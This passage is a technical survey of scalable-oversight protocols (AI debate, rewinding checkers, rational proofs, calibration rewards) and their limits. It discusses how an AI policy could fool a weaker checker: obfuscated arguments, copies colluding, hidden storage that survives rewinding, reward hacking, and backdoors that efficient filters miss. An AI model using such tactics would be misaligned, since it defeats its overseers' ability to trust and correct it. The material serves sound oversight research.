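One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her total, and says that four are between 0 and 7 and three are between 8 and 15. Bob challenges the second range, whose only primes are 11 and 13. Alice splits it again, into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the range from 12 to 15. After two more rounds she is claiming that 15 is prime, which the judge can reject because 15 is 3 × 5. A debate over the numbers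 below 2ⁿ takes n rounds, and the judge checks some additions and tests one number.

Debate works just as well when the models are counting unfair clauses, because the judge needs the expert's opinion on only one clause, and the expert receives an ordinary question. Debate therefore relativises, meaning that it still works when the judge and the models can consult an oracle, in this case the expert. Irving and colleagues prove that if both sides play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, whereas a judge who examines one model's answer and supporting evidence can decide only problems in NP.

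They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels, and the debaters, who saw the whole image, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

If Bob says nothing, or points to the range from 0 to 7, Alice wins with her false total. Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth, and that this may be unrealistic. The objection is slightly unfair, because the original proposal tries to produce a truthful debater by rewarding Bob for every lie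 he exposes. But the reward only works if Bob can find the lie. Two copies of one model may miss the same errors, or learn not to expose each other's. The gaming gap in a debate thus depends on the opponent as well as on the policy's own budget. Rational proofs use no opponent and instead try to set the reward for each answer so that the truth earns the most.

### What doubly-efficient debate adds

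To refute Alice's count of the primes below 2ⁿ, Bob has to know the true counts, and the best known methods for computing them take exponential time. The original theory gave both debaters unlimited computing power, so it didn't settle whether a liar would have the advantage in a debate between real models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues largely answered this question with protocols in which the honest side wins with polynomial work even if the liar has unlimited time.

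Their first theorem covers any computation that runs for T steps, uses S units of memory, and queries a judge whose answers never vary. The honest debater needs about T log T steps and the checker about S log T. The checker needs a constant number of human judgments however long the computation is, so a rater would see the same small number of sentences from a thousand-page contract as from a ten-page one.

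*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version for judgments that vary at random. At each step of the computation, one model states the probability that the next bit of the record is 1. The other model may stop it at any step, and the checker then uses the oracle to settle only that step. If the second model never objects, the first one wins. The guarantee covers computations in which a small shift in the judges' probabilities causes only a proportionate shift in the result.

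The debaters also need to consult the oracle, which they do by predicting what a human would say. Only the checker's questions go to a real person, so the human time required stays fixed as the models take on longer tasks. After training, the developer trusts the first model's output unless the second one objects, and asks no human.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* compares the aim of debate to that of cryptography, which is to prove guarantees under clearly stated assumptions. Two of the assumptions are that the models can write out their reasoning in steps a patient human could have judged, and that somebody argues for the truth. Even a truthful debater may face an obfuscated argument, whose flaw is too hard to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries to solve this problem.

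### Spot checks for robust computations

Chen and colleagues do without the second model by restricting the task. They consider computations whose output stays the same when a few of the oracle's answers change. Guan and colleagues use a version of their definition. Suppose that a computation C asks q yes-or-no questions on input x. Take any list w of q answers and run C on those answers instead of asking the oracle O. Then C is ε-robust on x if

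|{ j : wⱼ ≠ O(questionⱼ(w)) }| ≤ εq implies C(x, w) = Cᴼ(x),

where questionⱼ(w) is the j-th question that C asks when it runs on w, and Cᴼ(x) is the output with the oracle's real answers. If one false answer leads C to ask different questions later, true answers to those questions do not count as further errors.

Suppose 1,000 experts vote on a proposal that needs more than half the votes, and 700 vote yes. Reversing the outcome requires changing 200 votes, so the computation is ε-robust for ε = 0.199. If the proposal needs all 1,000 votes and gets them, changing one vote reverses the outcome, so the computation is not robust at all.

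Robustness makes random spot checks effective. To support a false output, a policy must supply a list of answers in which more than a fraction ε are wrong. A checker that compares t randomly chosen answers with the oracle's misses all the wrong ones with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. This works only if the policy fixes its whole list before the checker reveals which entries it will inspect. The list may have millions of entries, so the checker cannot read it all.

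One of the protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* solves this with cryptography.

1. The policy runs the computation, records every question and answer, and sends a short fingerprint of the record.
2. It gives a short interactive proof that some record with this fingerprint leads to the claimed output.
3. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random. The policy reveals them and shows that they match the fingerprint, and the checker puts the same questions to the oracle.

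With ε = 0.1, the checker asks 20 questions and misses a bad record with probability at most 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Repeating the protocol makes the error smaller. The fingerprint binds the policy only as long as the policy cannot find two records with the same fingerprint, so this checker depends on a hardness assumption, as the login server did. Chen and colleagues also give statistically sound protocols for robust computations. These require more work from the checker, and that work grows with the size of the computation and with the number of stages at which new questions depend on earlier answers.

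They also give a protocol for computations that need not be robust. It applies when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, and the checker makes only one query. A database can be converted into such a polynomial, but a human expert can't, because the checker's query may again be a meaningless question like the one encoded as 10, 7 and 2.

### Rewinding the model

Guan and colleagues remove the fingerprint by using a developer's ability to save a model's complete state and restore it later, which nobody can do to an ordinary adversary.

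Suppose the policy has worked out its record but does not send it. The checker saves the policy's state as soon as the record is complete. It queries entry 17, notes the reply, restores the saved state and queries entry 4,802. The restored policy has no trace of the first query, so its reply can depend only on the saved state and the second query. Without the restore, the policy could choose its second reply to suit the first.

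When the policy's state is saved, its reply to every question the checker might ask is already fixed. Together these replies form a complete record, even if the policy never wrote it down. The checker makes its random choices only after the save, so a cheating policy can do no better than one that hands over a complete record in advance, and the soundness error stays the same. The saved state must include the policy's source of random numbers, because otherwise its replies could differ from one run to the next.

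Blum and Kannan's program checkers needed a program whose answers did not depend on earlier questions. Rewinding gives a policy with memory this property. An older way to get the same effect is to question two provers who cannot communicate. In the standard version, the checker tests the first prover by repeating one of its questions, chosen at random, to the second. This makes each lie much less likely to be caught than with rewinding.

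The main theorem in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* covers any ε-robust computation whose questions to the oracle are short. After the checker has processed a description of the computation once, the following holds for each input:

- An honest policy always convinces the checker.
- A cheating policy succeeds with probability at most 1/3, however much computing power it has.
- The checker makes O(1/ε) queries to the oracle, meaning at most a constant times 1/ε. Apart from logarithmic factors, its running time depends only on 1/ε and the lengths of the input and output.
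- The honest policy's work grows in proportion to the size of the computation, plus a term of roughly 1/ε.

The error bound of 1/3 is the sum of the bounds for three possible failures. The checker may fail to detect that a record does not lead to the claimed output (1/12), recover an entry wrongly (1/12), or miss every false answer in its spot checks (1/6). The checker can restore the policy to its initial state and repeat the whole test with new random choices. Each repetition divides the bound by three, so 26 repetitions bring it below one in a trillion.

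The table compares these protocols with doubly-efficient debate.

| Protocol | What it requires | Soundness | Queries to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | A truthful debater | Against any liar | Constant |
| Fingerprinted record (Chen and colleagues) | A robust computation and a hardness assumption | Computational | O(1/ε) |
| Polynomial oracle (Chen and colleagues) | An oracle of low degree and a hardness assumption | Computational | One |
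| Rewinding (Guan and colleagues) | A robust computation and control of the model's state | Statistical | O(1/ε) |

### Tests on handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with a judge like the one in the debate experiment, a classifier that guesses a digit from six pixels. It is correct on 59.4% of random views. The computation ran the classifier on many random views of one image and accepted a proposed digit if more than half of the guesses matched it. The number of views ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million).

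At a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, the checker made a median of about 76 queries to the classifier at every size. The number hardly changed because the median robustness stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. At ε = 0.3, 80 spot checks bring the chance of missing every false answer below 2⁻⁴¹. Running the largest computation directly takes 2²⁶ queries, about 840,000 times as many as the 80 spot checks.

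The saving in time was smaller. The checker became faster than direct evaluation only above about seven million queries, and at the largest size it took about an eighth of the time. The honest prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. This comparison favors direct evaluation, because the classifier's answers were stored in a table and each lookup took a fraction of a nanosecond. If every query went to a person or a large model, the checker would be faster than direct evaluation at much smaller sizes.

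The experiment is modest evidence about supervising AI. The researchers chose 50 images for which the computation was fairly robust. They also concede that a checker could estimate a majority without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol becomes useful when the computation does more with the answers than take a majority, or chooses later questions based on earlier answers, and these computations did neither. The reported runs used honest provers, so the figure of 2⁻⁴⁰ comes from the proof, not from tests with cheating provers.

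A second test measured how much time rewinding saves. The researchers took Flock, an existing cryptographic proof system for ordinary computations without an oracle, and replaced its fingerprints with rewinding. The prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, partly because the researchers lowered the security target from 128 bits to 40. Flock uses 128 bits because a prover working offline can retry until it gets favourable challenges. A rewound prover gets only one attempt per run, and the checker sees it, so the researchers accepted 40 bits. At that level, if a policy submitted a million false claims in training, the chance that even one passed would be about one in a million.

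### Hidden memory and fragile judgments

Rewinding works only if it erases everything the policy could have learned from earlier questions. Guan and colleagues stress that soundness fails if a cheating model has outside storage. A coding agent that can write to a disk could leave itself a note about entry 17 and read it after being restored. It could also send the note to another running model. The developer would have to cut off such channels during the check or rewind them too. Even then, restoring a large model takes time, which the theorem does not count.

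Robustness is the more serious restriction. Chen and colleagues consider it a natural assumption, because human judgment is error-prone and a result that changes with a few judgments means little. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority. This works for a vote but not for the contract, where one bad clause can ruin the whole document.

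Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses, all of them acceptable, and 101 experts judge each one. Altering 51 of the 1,010,000 judgments would turn the majority against one clause and change the verdict. That is about one judgment in 20,000, so ε must be smaller than that, and a single run of the rewinding protocol would need about 35,000 judgments, compared with 10,000 for asking one expert about every clause. More experts per clause would not help, because the number of votes needed to overturn one clause grows in proportion to the total number of judgments.

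Debate handles this contract easily, since an honest opponent points to the bad clause. A developer who can't rely on such an opponent gets a guarantee only for tasks in which no small set of judgments decides the outcome. High-stakes work often doesn't meet this condition, because one security hole can make a program unsafe and one false step can invalidate a proof.

These protocols also depend on the oracle being right, because they establish only what the computation would output given the judge's answers. If most of the classifier's guesses favour the wrong digit, the protocol certifies that digit and rejects any claim that the majority chose the right one. Robustness allows for scattered mistakes: if a computation is ε-robust with an ideal judge, its output stays the same with a real judge who errs on at most a fraction ε of the questions the computation asks. Robustness doesn't protect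 against a policy that has learned to write clauses that most experts misjudge.

Finally, the checker needs a description of the computation, even if the checker is too weak to run it. Chen and colleagues leave open whether similar protocols could work for tasks people do not know how to do. To have a research plan checked, the developer would first have to write down which questions to ask the experts and how their answers determine whether the plan is good.

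## Payment rules under which truth earns the most reward

Interactive proofs end in a verdict, which a developer can turn into a reward of 1 or 0. A reward can also take values in between. A checker that sets those values well can make the true answer earn the most reward, even if it never determines whether the answer it received was true.

Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, introduced a formal model of such payments. Their prover wants as much money as possible and is neither honest nor malicious. The prover and verifier exchange messages, the verifier computes a payment from them, and the expected payment is highest only when the verifier ends up with the right answer. This is the closest formal model of a weak checker that sets rewards. Campanelli and Datta, in *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational*, remark that the "verifier" here is really a "rewarder".

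### Paying for a count

Azar and Micali's main example is counting the assignments that satisfy a formula, the same problem addressed by the sum-check protocol. Their protocol needs one message and one random draw.

1. The policy states p, the fraction of assignments that it claims satisfy the formula.
2. The checker draws one assignment at random and sets b to 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not.
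3. The checker pays 1 − (p − b)².

Azar and Micali pay exactly twice this amount, which makes no difference to the incentives. Let q be the true fraction. Since b is 1 with probability q, the expected payment is

q[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − q)[1 − p²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

The policy controls only the last term, so it earns the highest average reward by stating p = q. Any other claim lowers that average by (p − q)².

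For the formula in the sum-check example, q is 5/8. A policy that states 5/8 earns 0.766 on average, while one that states 6/8 earns 0.750. But in an episode where the drawn assignment satisfies the formula, the false claim of 6/8 earns more, 0.938 compared with 0.859 for 5/8.

The checker has to square the error. If the reward were 1 − |p − b| instead, the expected reward would rise steadily with p whenever q is above one half, and the policy would do best by claiming that every assignment works. Statisticians call a payment rule strictly proper if only an honest report maximises the expected reward. The squared rule, known as the Brier score, is one of the oldest strictly proper rules.

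This scheme needs no hardness assumption, because the equation holds no matter how much the policy can compute. A policy that cannot count the assignments earns the most by stating its best estimate. Azar and Micali extend the method to every problem in #P, the class of problems that involve counting a puzzle's solutions when each solution is easy to check. With many rounds of messages, rational proofs can handle exactly the problems in PSPACE, as ordinary interactive proofs can, so their advantage is that they use fewer rounds and simpler checks.

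### A lie that costs a trillionth

With n variables, a count that is wrong by one shifts p by 2⁻ⁿ and lowers the policy's expected payment by 2⁻²ⁿ, or about 10⁻¹² for n = 20. A perfectly rational prover would still tell the truth, but a reinforcement learner is trained on individual payments, which are noisy, rather than on expected ones.

Suppose 5/8 of the 2²⁰ assignments satisfy a formula. The true claim then earns either 0.859 or 0.609, depending on the draw, with a standard deviation of 0.121. A learner could compare the average payment for the true claim with the average payment for a slightly higher claim. The table gives the number of episodes per claim at which the noise in this comparison equals the difference. With that many episodes, the learner would still rank the two claims wrongly about one time in six.

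| Error in the claim | Expected loss | Episodes per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ten percentage points | 0.01 | About 600 |
| One percentage point | 0.0001 | About 3 million |
| One assignment in 2²⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | About 3.5 × 10²² |

At a billion episodes a second, the comparison in the last row would take more than two million years. Multiplying every payment by a trillion would not help, because it would multiply the noise by a trillion too.

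A developer can reduce the noise if the policy outputs p directly as a number. The reward is then a known function of p, so the developer can differentiate it instead of learning by trial and error which claims earn more. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) makes this point about classification: when the correct label is known, training directly on the scoring rule reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning, without the sampling noise. In the counting example, detecting an error of one assignment would still take about 260 billion draws. The checker could instead try all 1,048,576 assignments itself. It could not do that with 100 variables, where the loss from miscounting by one is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹.

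The rule is much better at correcting large errors. Six hundred episodes is a small number in training, and they don't all have to use the same formula. A policy that overestimates by ten percentage points across many formulas can learn to stop overestimating from one random assignment per formula, whereas a checker would need about 2,300 random assignments to estimate a single formula's fraction to within one percentage point. So a developer could plausibly use the reward to teach good estimates, but not exact counts.

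### Making wrong answers cost more

Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018) object in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* that under earlier protocols an honest prover may earn only "a fraction of a cent more" than a dishonest one. Researchers therefore measure a protocol by its reward gap, the least a prover loses by giving a wrong answer when the largest possible payment is 1. Some papers state the inverse of this number and call it the utility gap.

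The gap also has to outweigh the effort of finding the answer. Azar (2014), in *Super-Efficient Rational Proofs*, points out that if each step of computation reduces a prover's net reward, the prover may do better by skipping the work and answering 0. A developer who deducts even a billionth of a point for long reasoning would create the same problem in the 20-variable example.

Azar restricts the problems. He gives protocols in which a wrong answer reduces the reward by at least one over a polynomial in the length of the input, while the verifier's running time grows only with the logarithm of that length. They cover, for example, circuits with a fixed number of layers in which each gate tests whether enough of its inputs are 1. Miscounting N items by one reduces the reward by 1/N², so the restriction helps because it keeps N small. N is only the length of the list when the items are written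 out in the input, but it is 2ⁿ when they are the possible assignments of a formula with n variables. Azar also concludes that, under standard assumptions, no such improvement is possible for #P, where the budget has to be exponential.

A polynomial gap in reward may still be far too small for training. For example, a policy that miscounts a list of a million entries by one loses only 10⁻¹².

For some problems, the gap in reward between right and wrong answers does not shrink as the input grows. Suppose a checker gives 1 for an assignment that satisfies a formula, 1/2 for the answer "unsatisfiable" and 0 for an assignment that fails. A prover that can solve every formula loses half a point by answering wrongly, whether or not the formula has a solution. But if a real policy searches and finds nothing, its best move is to answer "unsatisfiable" and get half a point, even if a solution exists,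 so the checker would be wrong to believe that answer. Ordinary interactive proofs avoid this problem because their soundness doesn't depend on the prover being able to find the truth.

Developers already use a simple kind of rational proof when they reward a policy for the quality of the best solution it can find. Azar and Micali show that if the reward involves no randomness, rational proofs amount to optimisation problems of this kind. In Wei's hexagon puzzle, for example, a smaller hexagon earns a higher reward, so the policy does best by finding the smallest possible one, even though the checker never confirms that nothing smaller exists.

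In another approach, the checker questions several provers and compares their answers. In *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015), the provers can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once questioning starts. Unlike debaters, they share the payment and gain nothing from exposing each other. With two provers and three rounds of messages, a checker can settle questions whose certificates would be exponentially long, and a wrong answer still lowers the team's payment by a constant amount. However, the theorem assumes provers with unlimited computing power, and two copies of a language model have far less.

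### Why a high payment is not a certificate

An honest policy's average payment depends on the formula. It is 1 − q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of assignments that work, so the policy earns 0.75 when half of them work and 1 when none do. A policy that falsely claims 10% for a formula with no solutions earns 0.99, far more than a true claim of 5/8. The checker therefore can't use the payment to decide which claims to trust. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018) show that a rational proof can be converted into an ordinary one if the expected payments for yes and no instances are noticeably far apart. The counting scheme does not meet that condition.

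The same variation gives a policy a reason to steer towards predictable questions. If it can choose its own formulas, it should pick ones that almost no assignment satisfies. Azar and Micali found a related problem in protocols with several rounds, where a prover may lie early to earn more later. They fix it by shrinking each payment relative to the one before, so that all future payments together are less than the smallest loss from lying now. For 20 variables, the second payment would be about a trillionth of the first, which would have almost no effect on learning.

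### Conditions for the payment to work

A rational proof protects only against a prover whose goal is to maximise its expected payment. A policy with another goal can give a false answer and accept the loss, and a loss of 10⁻¹² would deter almost no such policy. Reinforcement learning pushes policies towards higher payments, but the table shows that this push is far too weak to correct small errors.

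The checker also has to draw its samples honestly and, as in Freivalds's check, only after the policy has answered. A policy that knows which assignment will be drawn can state p = 1 or p = 0 to match it and earn the full payment of 1, whereas a truthful answer earns 0.766 in the example with five solutions out of eight. Azar and Micali assumed an honest verifier. Campanelli and Datta studied replacing the verifier's random choices with a public hash function, a common technique in cryptography, and broke two well-known rational proofs modified this way. In one kind of attack, the prover reuses an honest proof for an input that differs only in places the verifier will not read.

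Both requirements are separate from computational hardness. Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, cite a rational proof that would work even if P equaled NP. They call a protocol that also relies on a cryptographic assumption a "rational argument", and they build one for polynomial-time computations that is efficient enough to run on ordinary hardware. They also prove that short rational proofs with a noticeable reward gap cannot exist for all of NP, so an assumption is unavoidable for some tasks.

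Finally, the quantity the checker samples has to capture the task. This can work even when the task requires human judgment because, unlike in sum-check, the checker asks an expert about a real item. For example, a policy could state what fraction of a contract's clauses are acceptable, and the checker could show one random clause to an expert and reward the policy by the same rule.

But under this rule, a policy loses almost no reward for missing the one bad clause that ruins a contract. If one clause in 10,000 is bad, claiming that all are acceptable lowers the average reward by only 10⁻⁸, and a learner would need about two trillion expert judgments per claim to detect the difference. For a research plan, nobody knows what the checker should sample.

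### Scoring rules in language model training

Rational proofs appear mostly in work on outsourced computation. For example, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cites them when discussing how to check a model's inference, not its training. But scoring rules have become a common way to train language models to state how confident they are.

The usual reward for a question with a known answer is 1 if the model is right and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't penalize confident guesses. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) has the model state a confidence p along with its answer and sets the reward to b − (p − b)², where b is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the answer has probability q of being correct, the model maximizes its average reward by stating its honest confidence, p = q, which earns q − q(1 − q) = q². This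 reward grows with q, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

Without the first b, the rule would favour deliberate mistakes. A model would lose nothing by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence, but would lose 0.16 on average by giving an answer with an honest confidence of 80%. Adding b fixes this for the Brier score but not for every proper rule. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, an answer given with an honest confidence of 50% would score about −0.19 on average, still below the absurd answer's score of zero.

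Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They removed some relevant passages so that the model would often lack information. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% under the usual reward, but the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other datasets, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 under the usual reward and 0.40 before training.

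A model could close the calibration gap on HotpotQA by stating 62% every time, so calibration alone is little help in deciding which answers to trust. The trained model's confidence scored a useful but modest 0.69 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Several other groups have used similar rules. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes models directly on a version of the Brier score, and *RL-ARC* (2026) rewards calibrated confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies a wider family of rewards, in which the reward for a correct answer may depend on the stated confidence, and reports "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets. A theorem about which report earns the most reward therefore does not establish what training on that reward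 will produce.

Damani and colleagues' checker relies on stored answers, whereas Azar and Micali's only needs to draw a random assignment. Damani and colleagues' method makes a model report its uncertainty more accurately, but it does not let a weak checker score tasks it could not score before. If a stored answer is wrong, the model earns the most by giving that answer with high confidence.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tries to replace stored answers with peer prediction, which scores a model's answer by how well it helps to predict the answers of others. A classical theorem shows that honest answers maximise this score if all participants have the same prior beliefs. The paper calls that assumption unrealistic and proves that a large and diverse enough pool of participants can replace it. This is closer to what a weak checker needs, but the score still depends on what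 the participants know, so it won't reveal a misconception they all share.

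## Cases where computational hardness protects the policy from the checker

Computational hardness protects whoever sets the hard problem. The login server can bind a cleverer attacker because it draws the passwords at random and keeps them secret. In training, the policy often sets the problem, because it writes the output that the checker has to judge. A policy could easily fill its output with products of large primes that a checker could not factor in years.

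The policy may not need a secret or more computing power than the checker to mislead it. It can write an argument for a false claim in which nobody, including the policy itself, can find the error.

### A false claim split into plausible parts

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments from 2020 in which people debated physics problems before a judge who knew less physics. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call an obfuscated argument. Such arguments are a serious obstacle to verification, though Christiano argued two years later that verification is much easier than generation.

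In a simple example based on factoring, Alice falsely claims that 91 is prime. Bob can prove her wrong without finding a factor, because dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, and the remainder would be 1 if 91 were prime. A composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, so Alice splits her claim into two parts. She says that no number from 2 to 5 divides 91, and that no number from 6 to 9 does. Bob has to choose which part to examine, but he can't use his remainder test to work out which one is false.

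With 91, Bob can try the divisions and find 7. But suppose the number is the product of two random 300-digit primes. The remainder test still takes a fraction of a second, but Alice can divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and in each later round divide the range Bob picked into ten more. After three rounds there are 1,000 possible ranges, so if Bob guesses, he ends up in the right one once in 1,000 debates. It takes about 300 rounds to reach single numbers that the judge can test, so in practice he would never find the factor.

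Bob knows that Alice's claim is false and says so, but he loses because he can't always pick the right range. If he could, he would have the factor after 300 picks, so a Bob who reliably wins this debate is a factoring algorithm, and no such Bob exists if factoring is hard. This reduction is like the one for the login server, except that it protects the liar. Making both debaters equally strong does not help, because Alice doesn't know the factor either. Irving and colleagues' original theorem avoids the problem only by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power.

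Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to defeat debate. Bob has a short proof, and he might persuade the judge that any mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor. They worry more about questions where the honest side has no such proof.

### What the judge sees

The method also works without factoring. To defend a false claim F, Alice can pick a statement A that both debaters consider about 50% likely, then claim both "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, the first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. Alice can repeat a slightly more careful version of this split on each new claim, so that exactly one of all the resulting claims is false. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, and twenty produce more than a million.

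A judge who checks one of the 1,024 claims at random will miss the false one 99.9% of the time, so as a reward checker this judge would have a soundness error of 0.999. If the judge instead distrusted any argument that Bob says contains an error, a dishonest Bob could defeat a correct argument by saying that one of its 1,024 steps must be wrong but he can't tell which. An honest Bob would say the same about an obfuscated argument. To have a 50% chance of finding the false claim, the judge would have to check 512 claims. Barnes and Christiano concede that with enough compute to check that many, one could skip the debate and have both debaters write out their whole arguments.

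The physics debates suggest that honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Two honest arguments had each grown to about 30 claims when less than half of the structure was filled in. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

An expert may also believe the right answer for reasons that don't fit into a debate. One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated, but the expert's only evidence may be a feeling, from working on hundreds of physics problems, that the opponent's approach is messy. A trained model may have learned many things this way, from patterns in data rather than from steps it can show to a judge.

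Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only claims in MA, a version of NP in which the checker may flip coins. That is much less than the PSPACE of the original theorem. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by accepting a similar limit, since the debater must write out the full argument. For example, a coding model would have to document how and why every piece of its code works.

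### Estimating instead of locating

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part she thinks he has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she has the direction right, she gains the amount by which his estimate is off. Otherwise, she loses that amount.

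Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, of which one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one of them is false. If Alice picks a part and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" also has an average payoff of zero. The hard problem now works against Alice, because she can profit only if she knows something about where her own error is.

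The full protocol repeats this for d rounds and ends with a human judgment. Alice gets a small reward for agreeing with Bob's first estimate, and in later rounds she can also earn rewards for catching inconsistencies between his estimates. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob of limited size can keep her average reward close to what her correct answers alone would earn.

But Bob can use the same estimates to defeat a true claim. If all ten parts are true and Alice's claim needs every one of them, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true and say that exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about the whole claim but only ten percentage points off on each part, so Alice gains 0.1 by correcting him. If he repeats this in the next round, his error on each smaller part is only one percentage point.

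The protocol therefore requires stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in the probability of each part changes the overall answer with probability at most ρε. When all ten parts must be true, ρ is 10. Suppose instead the claim is that most of 99 studies find a drug effective, and 66 of them do. Overturning the majority requires 17 of those 66 to be wrong, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. An honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, which grows as ρ shrinks.

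The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and a July 2026 revision included their correction and added them as authors.

### What the estimates leave unsolved

Only an honest prover needs a stable argument. If Alice is lying, Bob can keep her reward low even when her argument is unstable. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore describes stability as a requirement for usefulness, not safety. When an honest argument is unstable, a reward checker may fail to reward it, which is better than rewarding a dishonest one.

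Still, the protocol solves only half of the original problem. Barnes and Christiano wanted to accept large true arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones, but this protocol rejects both when the arguments are fragile, as mathematical proofs are. The paper suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use estimates only for the rest, which seems sensible when a claim can be split that way.

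The theorem also shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to train him. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has. The bound on his size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. For ten parts, that factor is about a billion. The bound may be loose, but unless the splits are very small, it allows Bob far more computing power than "comparable" suggests. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so Bob may still fail on particular ones.

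*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports an attempt to train both the prover and the estimator, using language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long passages. The estimator's calibration did not reliably improve, and the prover's average reward stayed negative or near zero. In a sample transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn through gradient-based training, rather than scale. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because models that cannot break a claim into relevant parts are not really carrying out the protocol. Guan and Hou do not regard the result as a refutation of the protocol, and they did not test obfuscated arguments.

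### A limit on what any debate can check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent protocol that drops the probability estimates. Alice states which parts of her argument are true, and Bob either objects that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a part at random to examine further.

For example, Alice may claim that 66 of 99 papers support her conclusion and that a majority would settle it. If the majority is actually against her, at least 17 of those 66 papers do not support her, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one by checking a paper at random. If he finds one, he can object, and Alice loses. If she claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false one could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50.

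With five levels of such splits and ρ at most 4, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 4⁻⁵, or one in 1,024. About 3,000 repetitions are therefore enough to catch it 95% of the time, even though the whole argument could have 99⁵ final claims, more than nine billion. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for each question. Honest play is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

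Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgment is an oracle. Even if Bob is honest and sees the whole argument, he and the judge must together make on the order of ρᵈ queries. For a fragile argument with a million separate steps that must all be true, that means about a million queries. They leave open whether Bob could do better by using his own ability to solve the problem.

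Stability is closely related to the robustness that Chen and colleagues and Guan and colleagues require with a single prover. For the contract with one bad clause, adding a second model removes that requirement only if the honest opponent can find the clause.

### Worst cases and trained policies

Some cryptographic results favour the policy more directly. Under standard assumptions, a trained model can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find. *Lecture 18* (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026) explains that, under similar assumptions, a filter that uses much less compute than the model it guards cannot catch every harmful prompt.

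Both results are claims that a bad model exists, and in the filtering result somebody has to build that model on purpose. Gluch and colleagues stress that the theorem does not make an arbitrary deployed model vulnerable. A developer who gets a model from an untrusted supplier should worry about it. The theorem gives much less reason to think that a policy would develop such a structure in ordinary training, because reinforcement learning usually improves a policy in small steps that each increase its reward, and half of a cryptographic mechanism would probably receive none.

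Obfuscated arguments are a more realistic danger because they require no secret and no special model. People produced them in ordinary language during the physics debates. A policy could also produce one by accident if it makes an error in a long argument and nobody locates it. If the judge rewards the argument, training will encourage more like it.

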